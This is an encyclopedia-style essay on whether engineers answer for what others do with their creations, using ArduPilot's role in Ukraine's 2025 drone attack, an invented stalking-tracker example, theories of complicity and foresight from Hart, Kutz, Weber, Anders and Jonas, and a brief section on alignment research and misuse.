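# Engineers' Moral Responsibility for What Others Do with Their Creations

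## What it means to leave a technology's uses to others

Engineers' moral responsibility for downstream use is a question in applied ethics about what the makers of a technology owe, and what they must answer for, once other people have it. Downstream use is whatever others do with a creation after its maker releases or delivers it. Many makers answer that they build the tool, and that users, employers or governments decide what to do with it. Leaving those decisions to others is a handover. The handover defence is the claim that a handover clears the maker of responsibility.

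A recent case shows most of the difficulties. Hobbyists first wrote the autopilot program ArduPilot for model aircraft, and it now also steers boats, ground rovers and small submarines. It is open source, so anyone may read, copy and alter the code. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used it to attack bomber bases deep inside Russia. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the method. Agents smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, reportedly unaware of what they were carrying, parked near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. Each carried a small hobby-type computer, a webcam and a modem for the Russian mobile network, which pilots outside the country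 used to fly them. Such a connection lags and drops out, so ArduPilot kept each aircraft level, on course and at its height until the next command arrived. Lawfare, a national-security publication, also inferred from the released footage that the drones ran ArduPilot.

Ukraine counted more than 40 aircraft struck in its drone attack, which used the open source program ArduPilot. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) gives the American figure as about 20 hit, 10 of them wrecked. Jason Short, one of ArduPilot's creators, wrote that he would not have predicted this "in a million years" and had only wanted to make flying robots. *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* (404 Media) reports that another creator, Chris Anderson, commented under footage of the attack that this was ArduPilot, "launched from my basement 18 years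 ago".

Amanda Brock came much closer than either man to offering a defence. She is chief executive of OpenUK, a British body that represents open-source software, and she told Hamill that anyone, Russia as much as Ukraine, may use such software for any lawful purpose. She said of who uses it and why, "we leave that to the law makers and regulators". She compared restricting open source because of a drone attack to banning knives after a stabbing.

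Spelled out, the handover defence has four premises:

1. Making a thing and using it are separate acts.
2. A competent person freely chooses the use.
3. The maker's role ends at delivery.
4. Some institution governs the use.

The maker concludes that the downstream use is for someone else to answer for.

The premises support different conclusions, and any of them can be false while the others are true. Two concern who did the harm: making and using are separate, and the user chose freely. These shift blame from the maker to an intervening agent, a person whose own choice comes between the maker's act and the harm. The other two concern what the maker should be doing now. They imply that the maker need do nothing, because the job is finished and someone else has taken over responsibility for how the technology is used.

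In ArduPilot's case, the last two look weaker than the first two. Volunteers still maintain the program and decide which changes to accept, so it is hard to say when it was delivered. It is also hard to name a regulator that could have told Ukraine's security service not to use it, or that could tell the Russian army the same today. Brock herself said that the rules in this situation are those of a war and are "very different".

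ArduPilot's developers have never left the uses of their software entirely to others. In their developer code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018), they pledge not to knowingly support turning ArduPilot vehicles into weapons, and to try to understand the intent behind a piece of work when they have reason to suspect such a use. The pledge binds only the developers, not people who download the code. When a worried user raised military drones in the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a reply on behalf of the team called the practice regrettable and said they could do little beyond not supporting or advertising weaponised versions. Another participant admitted they had always cringed a bit at the feature for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because working out where the flour will land is the same problem as aiming a bomb.

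Software engineers elsewhere reason in a similar way. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers who build components for AI systems, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites their 2023 study for the point that people in a modular chain take responsibility only for the parts they directly control. *Thinking Upstream* (2023) reports that developers near the start of the chain thought their work too "general purpose" to need ethical scrutiny, while those further down felt unequipped to repair the faults they inherited. If both groups are sincere, nobody is dealing with the ethical problems. Philosophers call one version of this the problem of many hands, in which a group seems responsible for an outcome although no single member can reasonably be held responsible.

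### Senses of responsibility

Part of the defence's appeal comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings that are easy to confuse. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in her chapter of *Hart on Responsibility*, edited by C. Pulman. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, in that it was his job. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in that he caused it, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts then found him criminally responsible for his negligence and civilly responsible for the loss of life and property.

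In *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, a philosopher's study of the excuses available to engineers, Davis (2010) distinguishes nine senses of responsibility. Five of them matter most for makers.

Simple causation is the sense in which a hurricane is responsible for a flood. The truck drivers were responsible for the burning bombers in this sense, and so were ArduPilot's developers. In faulty causation, the person also did something wrong or careless in causing the result, and this is the sense most naturally tied to blame. Liability is an obligation, created by what happened, to compensate, to apologise or sometimes to accept blame. Accountability is the narrower duty to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, or just by answering questions. The last sense is a person's domain of tasks, the things she is supposed to do, such as an ArduPilot maintainer's job of rejecting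 code written to support weapons.

A person can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. A customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop may owe the owner money though nobody would blame her, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* uses such a case to suggest that blame and the duty to compensate need separate justifications. Engineers can also be accountable before anyone knows who was at fault. Davis argues that they owe an accurate account of a disaster if their machine may have played a part in it. So a maker who proves herself blameless may still be responsible in other ways, such as owing compensation or an account of what happened.

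Davis discusses something close to the handover defence, which he calls the argument from neutrality. According to this argument, engineers should not answer for what people do with a technology because they cannot control it. Davis points out that even if the argument is sound, it could clear engineers only of misuses beyond their control, not of design flaws or uses they designed the technology for. In 2010 he added that he was still looking for a contemporary thinker who endorsed the argument, though he might have found one sooner among practitioners.

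He also notes that the arguments that cancel blame should cancel credit too, yet nobody seems keen to deny engineers credit. In her interview, for example, Brock left the question of the bombing to lawmakers, but she also mentioned drones that carry blood between London hospitals and asked for more recognition of what open-source contributors bring to society. A maker may be able to justify this difference, perhaps because she intended the hospital flights and not the bombing. But that justification rests on her intentions rather than on the fact that someone else chose the use.

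### Looking back and looking ahead

Backward-looking responsibility is being answerable or blameworthy for something that has happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome, been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and been free to act otherwise. Short's remark about a million years concerns the knowledge condition. Davis doubts that any of the three is strictly necessary. A careful driver who hits a cat that darts out between parked cars neither chose nor foresaw the accident, yet he ought to stop and see what he can do. Davis treats the conditions as reasons that strengthen or weaken a charge, and allows that causing harm may sometimes be enough by itself to create some obligation.

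Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something is done or prevented. A parent has it for a child, and Hart's captain had it for his passengers. (Davis would include liability and accountability here, since each gives a person something to do, but it is less confusing to group them with the past events that trigger them.) Forward-looking responsibility is connected to backward-looking responsibility, because people usually blame someone for an outcome when she had a duty to prevent it. But Van de Poel and Sand, in *Varieties of responsibility* (2018), warn that blaming innovators for product failures makes them less willing to learn from the defects and to take on responsibility for what comes next.

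For the handover defence, an excuse for starting a project does not also excuse continuing it. If Short could not have foreseen any military use when he began, he would not be to blame for beginning. That would not settle what the project should do once its members knew of such uses, as they did, at least in general terms, by January 2018, when the code of conduct mentioned weapons by name.

A maker also does not have to wait for someone to assign her a task. The main claim of Davis's paper is that engineers acquire much of their responsibility by taking it on, individually or as a profession, and that nothing about technology or organisations prevents this. ArduPilot's developers took on responsibility when they voted to keep the project out of weapons work. Whether they took on enough is a separate question, and Davis declines to say how much is enough for engineers in general.

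### Dual-use technology

A technology is dual-use when it is suited to both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. In export control, the term more narrowly covers goods with both civilian and military applications. The two meanings should be kept separate because some military uses are defensible and much serious harm does not involve the military. Many people would defend, for example, an attack on bombers that were launching missiles at Ukrainian cities.

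Hardware makers face the same situation as ArduPilot. In May 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence recovered an STM32 microcontroller from a downed Russian Geran-4 drone, according to TechRadar's *Tiny European chips power thousands of lethal Russian drones*. The STM32, a small computer on a single chip, is made by the European company STMicroelectronics. Ukraine's database of recovered weapons parts had 270 entries for the company by then, more than twice as many as for any other European chipmaker. CEPA's *Western Chips Power Russia's War* describes one Kh-101 cruise missile that contained 31 foreign components. CEPA cautions that this does not mean Western firms sell to Russia, since traders can easily route the parts through third countries. The Kh-101 is one of the missiles that the bombers hit in June 2025 were built to carry, so there were civilian components on both sides of that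 attack.

In this case, governments tried to control the use with sanctions and export controls, but the chips arrived anyway. The premise that some institution governs use can therefore be true in law but not in practice. When a technology is called dual-use, its maker can expect the question of who is responsible for the harm to come up, but the label does not settle it.

### Alignment research

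Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue their intended aims. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment narrowly, calling an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He leaves out problems such as working out which thing is right, because they seem to him less urgent and likely to need different techniques. A researcher who adopts this division of labour makes AI follow its operators' intentions and leaves misuse and legitimacy to governance, meaning laws, regulators and institutional rules. Misuse is the harm done by people who deliberately direct a technology to bad ends, and legitimacy is whether those who direct it have a rightful claim to do so. If the researcher adds that she therefore has nothing to answer for on either count, she is making a handover defence. Not everyone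 in the field accepts the narrow definition. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds that people use the term for different and sometimes conflicting goals, and *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) objects that following an operator's intent does not guarantee fit with public values. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse of future, generally intelligent systems. They conclude that good governance seems essential, but not that alignment work should stop, since they think misaligned systems would be catastrophically dangerous too. Their conclusion supports leaving misuse to governance only if good governance is actually in place.

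### The order of judgement

It is best to judge a maker's handover defence in stages. The first is to examine the excuses: the user chose freely, nobody could have foreseen the harm, the tool was a general one, a professional role permits indifference to outcomes, the work was shared, or someone else would have done it. Courts have ruled on several of these, and their rulings are a useful check on philosophers' answers. The second stage is to consider the mistakes people make when they judge harm done through others, because an excuse can seem convincing for reasons that have little to do with its merits. The third is to compare the maker's options, which range from handing over the decision to refusing the work, setting conditions on it or restricting it, and to look at how each turned out for the inventors, physicists and biologists who tried it. This comparison matters because a maker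 whose excuses all fail may still have had no better option. The alignment case comes last because it draws on all three stages, and because the institutions to which alignment researchers would hand over the decisions are still being built.

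## Whether the user's free choice relieves the maker

The handover defence relies first on the user's free choice. An invented example helps test whether that choice is enough to relieve the maker of responsibility.

Suppose a toolmaker builds a small location tracker that people hide in bicycles and vans so that they can find them after a theft. It chirps now and then when it is away from its owner's phone, to warn anyone who is carrying one unawares, though traffic can drown out the noise. A man fixes one under his former wife's car, follows it to her new address and beats her. There are three variants:

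- **Public sale.** He buys the tracker in a shop, and the toolmaker has never heard of him.
- **Knowing sale.** He comes to her workshop and tells her that his wife left because he hit her, and that he means to find her and make her regret it. The toolmaker sells him a standard tracker.
- **Adapted sale.** He adds that the chirp might give him away, and she takes out the speaker for him.

The man chooses equally freely in all three cases. If his free choice were enough to relieve the toolmaker of responsibility, it would relieve her in the adapted sale too, and few people would accept that.

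### Hart and Honoré's rule

The classic legal version of the argument comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under their rule, quoted in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016), a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person intended the harm or recklessly risked it and was not acting in concert with the first. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whose views *Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain 2021) examines at length, called this the autonomy doctrine. He accepted that human behaviour has causes, and he offered the doctrine as a claim about who should answer for the result, not as a scientific theory. On his view, the last adult to act with a sound mind, full knowledge and no pressure from the first person replaces that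 person as the one who must answer for it.

Ordinary judgement seems to follow Hart and Honoré's principle about choice. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology and finds good support for it. This is evidence of how people think, but it does not yet justify the principle. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who held a similar view, admitted that its origin is "a bit mysterious".

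This rule relieves the toolmaker of responsibility in the public sale. It seems to relieve her in the knowing sale too, because it doesn't depend on what the first person knew, and selling a man something is not the same as acting in concert with him. The adapted sale probably falls outside the rule, since she and the buyer worked out together how to keep the tracker hidden.

Hart and Honoré also recognised an exception that is important for makers. A person who wrongly gives others the opportunity to do harm may have to answer for that harm, however freely the others act. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left his client's house unlocked while he went out, and a thief took jewellery. Although the thief acted freely, the court held the decorator liable, because the risk of theft was the reason he should have locked the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's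 *Causation in the law* groups providing opportunities with advising, helping and permitting. These are weaker relations than causing someone to act, but the law often attaches responsibility to them.

The exception changes what a maker has to show. She cannot get from "he chose it" to "I am not answerable" without also showing that it was not wrong to give him the opportunity. In the knowing sale, the reason not to sell is that this man will use the tracker to hunt for his wife, so her position is uncomfortably like the decorator's. (Courts have separate tests of knowledge and inducement for sellers.)

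Even apart from the exception, the decided cases fit the rule badly. Du Bois-Pedain mentions a suspect who used a hostage as a shield, and a police officer who shot the hostage dead. The officer acted voluntarily enough to make a civil negligence claim possible, yet the law still treated the suspect as a cause of the death. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her sleeping former lover. After months of constant pain, and after doctors had ruled out any improvement, he requested and received euthanasia in Belgium. His choice was about as deliberate and informed as a choice can be. The trial judge accepted that this defeated the murder charge, but the Court of Appeal sent the charge to the jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

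Du Bois-Pedain prefers an approach taken from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The more expectable a person's behaviour is, whether voluntary or not, the less it breaks the link with what someone else did earlier. Behaviour may be expectable because people commonly act that way, or because the first person had special information about this individual. The buyer's conduct in the knowing sale is expectable for the second reason. But Feinberg also considers how strong a push the first person gave. In *Wallace* the push was overwhelming. A tracker gives a man no reason to hit anyone, so on this measure the beating remains very much his own act. The two considerations often conflict for toolmakers, who tend to supply means rather than motives. Du Bois-Pedain adds that someone who consciously exploits another person's weakness cannot plead that only a slight push was needed. This would condemn a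 toolmaker who wanted the wife hurt, but its implications for one who only wanted the money are less clear.

### Whether a later agent makes any difference

In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denied that a later person's choice, by itself, lessens the earlier person's moral responsibility. He thought two people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. People often assume that the user's choice reduces the maker's responsibility because they picture responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided between the two. Zimmerman suggested that later agents seem to matter because other people are often hard to foresee and control. That difficulty can be a good excuse, but it doesn't depend on the user being a free agent, since unpredictable weather could excuse a maker in the same way.

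In one of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In another, the worker forgets to set the parking brake when a gale is coming, and the wind pushes the bulldozer backwards, damaging property. On Zimmerman's view, the worker is equally responsible in both cases if the vandal was as easy to foresee and guard against as the wind.

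The earlier person's conduct is still usually less risky, for an arithmetical reason. Suppose selling the tracker raises the chance that the man will hunt for his wife by 50 percentage points, and hunting for her brings a 40 per cent chance of a beating. The sale then adds a risk of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, which is half of what he adds by using the tracker. Bazargan-Forward accepts this point but thinks it is only part of the explanation. A chain of two natural events would reduce the risk in the same way, so the reduction does not depend on anyone's freedom.

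Bazargan-Forward thinks that a user also wrongs the maker by freely doing harm with the maker's creation. This makes the user worse but leaves open whether the maker is any better. The vandal damages property, and he also makes the worker contribute to the damage, and perhaps have to pay for it, for an end the worker rejects. The worker does not wrong the vandal in any comparable way. By the same reasoning, an abuser who buys a tracker in a shop wrongs its maker as well as his wife. But Bazargan-Forward also imagines a man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing the guns out of his car window in a crime-ridden part of town. A murderer who picks one up wrongs the man too, but the man would be a hypocrite to complain. The toolmaker in the knowing sale is in much the same position.

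Blomberg (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action*, applies the argument to an extreme case, with characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, with an 80 per cent chance of success. In the other, he truthfully tells Omar, a vengeful gunman, that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, knowing there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will then kill Mouzone, which Omar does. Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both versions, because in both he intended it, foresaw how it would happen and brought it about. Omar is also fully to blame in the second version. The criminal law would let Stringer go free in that version, and Blomberg allows that this may be sensible policy, since courts judge after the fact and know little about what Stringer could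 foresee.

Some philosophers object that nobody can cause another person's free act. Blomberg replies that this would make it hard to make sense of ordinary exchanges, such as asking for directions and getting an answer. Others point out that people are less reliable than guns, since Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg answers that this matters only to the extent that it affects what Stringer can foresee.

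Few makers resemble Stringer, however, because few want the harm. Blomberg bases his argument on people who intend the wrong, and he thinks people who bring it about recklessly or negligently are less than fully to blame. His argument fully applies to the adapted sale only if the toolmaker wants the wife hurt. If the toolmaker only wants the money, she is still responsible on Zimmerman's view for what she could foresee, and in the knowing and adapted sales she could foresee nearly everything.

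### Complicity

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The concept suits the maker's situation well, because the wrong is assumed to be the user's and the question is what part the maker played in it.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases accountability for what others do on participation. On his account, a person participates when she intends her act as her part in something that several people do together, and she is then accountable for what they do, whatever difference her own part made. Kutz's best-known example is the bombing of Dresden. So many airmen took part that hardly any of them made a difference to the result. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, imagines an airman who says he does not care that he belonged to a group that killed 35,000 civilians for no military purpose, because he had no effect on the number. Levine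 thinks there is something morally wrong with a person who could say that.

The public seller does not participate in anything with the abuser. In the adapted sale, the toolmaker and the buyer share a project, making a tracker that his wife will not notice, and Kutz's principle condemns the toolmaker even if the buyer could have removed the speaker himself in five minutes. The knowing sale is harder to condemn on this principle, because the toolmaker intends to sell a tracker, not to take part in tracking the buyer's wife. Kutz separately discusses people who merely facilitate a wrong, and treats theirs as a problematic kind of accountability. Anyone who thinks the knowing sale is plainly wrong may want a theory that does not require a joint intention.

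In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin count a person as complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong and knows that she is doing so, or is culpably ignorant of it. She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. In a later summary with the same title (2017), they distinguish complicity from carrying out a wrong jointly, which makes each person a principal with full responsibility, and from involvement that contributes nothing to the wrong.

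How much blame an accomplice deserves depends, for Lepora and Goodin, on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for contributing to it, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Her responsibility depends in turn on whether she acted voluntarily and what she knew. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

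Any numbers here are artificial, but they show how the formula works. Each factor ranges from 0 to 1, and we suppose that the beating has a badness of 0.8.

| Variant | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sale | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowing sale | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Adapted sale, for money | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Adapted sale, to help him hurt her | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

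A toolmaker who knows what the buyer plans to do with a tracker is wrong to sell it to him, even if she only wants the money. Removing the speaker for him is worse, because a silent tracker is more useful to him. A toolmaker who sells to the public is blameless only as long as her ignorance is innocent. If the toolmaker herself suggested removing the speaker, she would be helping to make the plan rather than just going along with it, a distinction Reagle also draws in *What is complicity?*. At some point she becomes a principal rather than an accomplice.

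Badness does not appear in the second half of the formula, so sharing the purpose of a petty theft adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a murder. Taken literally, the formula would even make someone blameworthy for sharing the purpose of an act that was not wrong, which cannot be right, because without a wrong there is nothing to be complicit in. If Ukraine's attack on the bombers was justified, ArduPilot's developers were not complicit in any wrongdoing that day, however much their code contributed. If another user commits a war crime with the same code, the developers are closer to the public seller, while a maintainer who knowingly wrote a better bomb release for that user would be like the seller in the adapted sale.

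The blame can also be outweighed. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong is itself wrong, but can still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. The toolmaker might be right to sell the man a tracker if that were the only way for the police to catch him.

### The reply that users are not mere causes

The maker's best reply is that all this treats users as predictable causes, like the wind that pushed the bulldozer, and so denies their agency. The House of Lords took a similar line in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man supplied heroin to a drug user who injected himself and died. Lord Bingham said that the law treats informed adults of sound mind as autonomous beings who make their own decisions, so the supplier had not caused the death. In practice, a toolmaker who tried to forecast her customers' crimes might also start turning away men with old convictions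 or men in the middle of a divorce. She would be treating them as offenders before they had decided anything, when most of them would only have tracked a bicycle.

The appeal to the buyer's free choice is a good argument against making a public seller screen all her customers. It is much weaker when the buyer has told the toolmaker what he has decided to do, because she does not have to guess from the kind of man he is. Refusing him takes his decision seriously. If she sells to him because he might change his mind, she assumes that he does not mean what he says. Predicting a choice also does not make it less free. In Blomberg's example, Stringer knows what Omar will probably do because he knows what Omar values, but Omar still decides whether to do it. If Zimmerman is right that blame is not divided like a pie, blaming the seller does not reduce the buyer's blame.

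The reply also depends on users being free and informed. Du Bois-Pedain finds it strange that the Lords' model of free choice in *Kennedy* was an addict craving his next fix. A maker can hardly appeal to the autonomy of customers who are children or addicts, or who do not understand what the product does.

That leaves the public seller in the strongest position, though mostly because she does not know which buyer will misuse the tracker. After selling 100,000, she may know very well that some buyers will. She can do something about that without treating any customer as a suspect, for example by making every tracker chirp more loudly, which might have warned the wife.

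## How far ahead a maker must look

The toolmaker's one remaining good excuse for selling trackers to the public was that she did not know which buyer would misuse one. But ignorance excuses people only when they are not to blame for it, so her excuse depends on how hard she should have tried to find out.

### The ordinary standard

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, takes her two main terms, recklessness and negligence, from Joel Feinberg. Recklessness is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk to oneself or others, and negligence is creating such a risk unknowingly when one should have known. In her example, someone sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. He is negligent if he never thinks about how to control the fire, and reckless if he knows it may spread and lights it anyway. In both cases he is morally responsible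 for the damage to neighboring land, even though he did not intend it.

Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the reason for taking it. Douglas compares speeding through a city to get an injured person to hospital with speeding for fun. The danger to pedestrians may be the same, but only the first driver has a good enough reason for creating it. Likewise, a maker can release something she knows is dangerous without being reckless if the benefits are large enough and she has done what she reasonably can to reduce the danger.

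People can be negligent by never considering a risk, considering it too hastily, or avoiding finding out how large it is. Feinberg also included people who weigh a risk conscientiously but have bad judgement, so an engineer who has filled in a risk assessment may still be negligent. Negligence doesn't require an accident either. Douglas points out that everything can go as planned and the harm can still be the planner's fault, because she should have planned further. Harm from downstream use usually happens without an accident, as it did when the tracker under the woman's car worked perfectly.

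The law often judges whether someone showed enough foresight by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Douglas thinks this is easier to answer for scientists than for most people, because they work in close communities that discuss risks in their journals, and they are used to arguing for the relevance of their research. Anyone judging what a scientist should have foreseen can look up what her colleagues were worrying about. It also seems fair to hold people to their own forecasts. A team that tells its funders which patients it will help in ten years cannot easily claim that the effects of its work were unforeseeable.

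However, colleagues can share a blind spot. The AI engineers who thought their components were too general to need ethical scrutiny would probably have met a standard based on what their colleagues foresaw. A maker should therefore treat what her colleagues foresee as a minimum.

Some checks, however, are possible only for insiders. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Hans Bethe studied the possibility and determined that it could not happen. Douglas asks who else could have thought of the danger or ruled it out. But Bethe could use physics only to predict what the bomb would do, not what governments would do with it.

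### Allowing for other people's failings

The sociologist Max Weber dealt with this harder kind of prediction in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture about politicians published in 1919. Someone who follows what he called an ethic of conviction (his translators call it an "ethic of ultimate ends") does what is right and leaves the results to God, while someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results. Weber's example of the first is a revolutionary trade unionist who is unmoved when shown that his action will set back his own class. If his good intentions lead to bad results, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God for making them stupid.

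Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility takes people's average failings into account, because he has no right to assume that they are good. On this view, a maker who says her product is fine and blames bad users has neglected part of her job. She has to plan for users' failings as she would for other conditions, like the dry grass in Douglas's field.

Weber did not think calculating consequences was enough. He said that no ethics can settle when a good end justifies dangerous means. He admired the mature person who feels responsible for consequences and still at some point says "Here I stand; I can do no other", and he concluded that the ethics of conviction and the ethics of responsibility supplement each other. A maker can therefore take consequences seriously and still refuse some work outright.

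### What people can make and what they can imagine

The philosopher Günther Anders thought that foresight could fail even when the facts were known. In June 1959 he wrote to Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who had given the go-ahead signal to the Hiroshima bomber. Eatherly was by then in a veterans' hospital in Texas, after two suicide attempts and a series of crimes. Anders told him that people can now become "guiltlessly guilty" by serving, like screws in a machine, in actions whose effects they cannot picture and would reject if they could. Their letters appeared in English as *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962).

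Anders explained the idea in his "Commandments in the Atomic Age", which he enclosed with a later letter. People can at best repent of one murder and may be able to imagine ten, he wrote, yet they can destroy a hundred thousand people without difficulty. He argued that the larger the deed, the less people's feelings hold them back. He concluded that everyone has a duty to stretch their imagination until they can grasp what human beings are making, so that they can accept or reject it.

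Anders also attacked a form of the handover defence. Under the division of labour, every problem belongs to some group of specialists, and the bomb belonged to politicians and soldiers. Other people learn they are not allowed to meddle and soon feel they do not need to. Anders answered that nobody is more competent than anyone else when the end of the world is at stake. Eatherly had raised a similar worry in his first reply, where he wrote that people would have to rethink their willingness to surrender responsibility to a party, union, church or state.

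Anders exaggerated, since Bethe was much more competent than most people to say whether the atmosphere would burn. Anders is more convincing if he meant that specialists have no special authority on whether a risk to everyone is worth taking. His "guiltless guilt" is also different from negligence. If Eatherly could not have known what the bomb would do, he is not to blame by the ordinary standard. Eatherly's story is also a weak basis for a theory. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, a review of three books about him, judged this one the worst. But the point about imagination does not depend on Eatherly, because a maker can know a casualty estimate and still give it no weight.

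### Jonas's imperative

Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, went further and argued that modern technology requires a new ethics. Earlier ethics, he said, assumed that the human condition was fixed, that the human good was easy to work out, and that human action did not reach far. It held nobody responsible for the remote effects of a well-meant and well-considered act. He argued that technology has made this ethics outdated because its effects now spread across the planet and into the distant future. They also accumulate and are often irreversible, so past experience is a poor guide.

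Jonas argued that people must try to know as much as the scale of their actions requires, and that ignorance no longer excuses them. But he thought they could not fully succeed, because the ability to predict lags behind the ability to build. So they must also admit what they do not know and treat it as a reason for restraint.

Jonas's imperative is to act so that the effects of one's action are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He did not think Kant's ethics could supply this. Kant asked whether a person could will her principle as a universal law without contradicting herself, and there is no contradiction in wanting people to be happy now and humanity to end later. Jonas thought only metaphysics could support the new imperative, and in 1972 he admitted that he was stuck. He addressed the imperative to public policy rather than private conduct, since one person's choices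 do not normally affect the survival of humanity. It therefore gives little guidance to the seller of trackers.

Douglas's account needs no new ethics, because she holds that a scientist's duty of care is the same in kind as a driver's. It is much heavier because scientists can do more harm and are nearly always in unfamiliar situations. That covers most of what Jonas wanted, since a reasonable person takes more care when the possible harm is greater. The philosopher Carl Mitcham, in an essay for BBVA OpenMind, similarly says that makers have to take more into account as their powers grow. The ordinary standard may fall short when the survival of humanity is at stake. Negligence is normally a wrong to the people it injures, and people who are never born are not injured in any ordinary sense. Anyone who thinks that extinction would be worse than the deaths it involved probably needs something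 like Jonas's principle as well.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas added the rule that people making decisions should give forecasts of disaster priority over forecasts of success. As Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Jonas argued for this rule because the stakes are so large and predictions so poor, and he based it on the axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity. Jonas also thought that people recognise what they do not want sooner than what they do want, so imagining a ruined future helps them discover what they value. People have to cultivate fear on behalf of distant generations because, unlike fear of an attacker, it does not arise by itself.

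### Whether the worst case should decide

One objection to a rule based only on the worst case is that every option, including doing nothing, may risk disaster. Suppose engineers could build a system for pushing asteroids off course. A large asteroid might one day wipe out humanity if they don't build it, but if they do, someone could use it to push a harmless asteroid towards the earth. The worst case is extinction either way, so the rule either forbids both options or gives no basis for choosing between them.

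The likelihoods matter. Suppose the chance of a natural impact this century is one in a million, and the system would prevent it. Building the system makes extinction a hundred times more likely if the chance of a fatal misuse is one in ten thousand, and a hundred times less likely if it is one in a hundred million. Nobody could estimate the chance of misuse so precisely, but even a rough estimate would be more helpful than knowing that the worst case is terrible.

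Jonas has a partial answer, because his axiom covers only threats to humanity as a whole and leaves most engineering to ordinary judgement. He also said that mere possibilities are enough for discovering what is at stake, though not for prediction. That suggests his rule is better applied after the worst case has been investigated. The physicists used their worst case to decide what to check before the test, and they went ahead once Bethe had checked it. If he had found a real chance of igniting the atmosphere, Jonas's rule would have been a very good reason to stop.

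### Who does the looking

Jonas considered whether someone might have to decide for most people if they cannot judge a forecast of disaster and do not want to change their habits. He doubted that representative government could protect future people, who have no votes and no lobby. He wrote of a possible need for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" and even for lies in the public interest. Kerry Whiteside, whom Dinneen discusses, concludes that Jonas's reasoning leads to authoritarian rule in the name of ecology.

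Dinneen thinks Jonas described the tyranny that an ecological collapse might make necessary as a warning, hoping to frighten people into restraint while they could still choose it. This reading has some support, since Jonas also wondered whether the grim truth might inspire people better than a lie. But he wrote that the change should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and the second half is hard to read as only a warning. Lying would also defeat his purpose, because the forecasts are uncertain, as Jonas admitted, and people who do not know the truth cannot correct the experts' mistakes.

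Karl-Otto Apel's alternative was to make looking ahead everyone's job. In *Uniwersalistyczna etyka współodpowiedzialności* (1996), a Polish version of an essay on shared responsibility, he wanted a concept of responsibility that does not reduce to individual accountability but also does not let individuals shift their responsibility onto institutions or social systems. He thus rejected the handover defence without making each engineer answer for everything. *In Memory of Karl-Otto Apel*, by René von Schomberg, explains that many effects of technology come from collective action and cannot be traced to one person's intentions, so holding one person to account for them would be unreasonable. It is reasonable, though, to expect informed people to take part in public debate about these effects, and to give a reason if they do not.

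Von Schomberg thinks that debate is often too general to settle what to do about a particular technology. He suggests adding formal technology assessments, and points to the precautionary principle in the European treaties, which lets governments act on reasonable concern about harm before the science is settled. A maker could also attend every conference and go on building exactly as before, which would still leave the responsibility to others. To mean anything, the duty to join the debate must at least require her to tell the others what she knows about her own work and be willing to change it.

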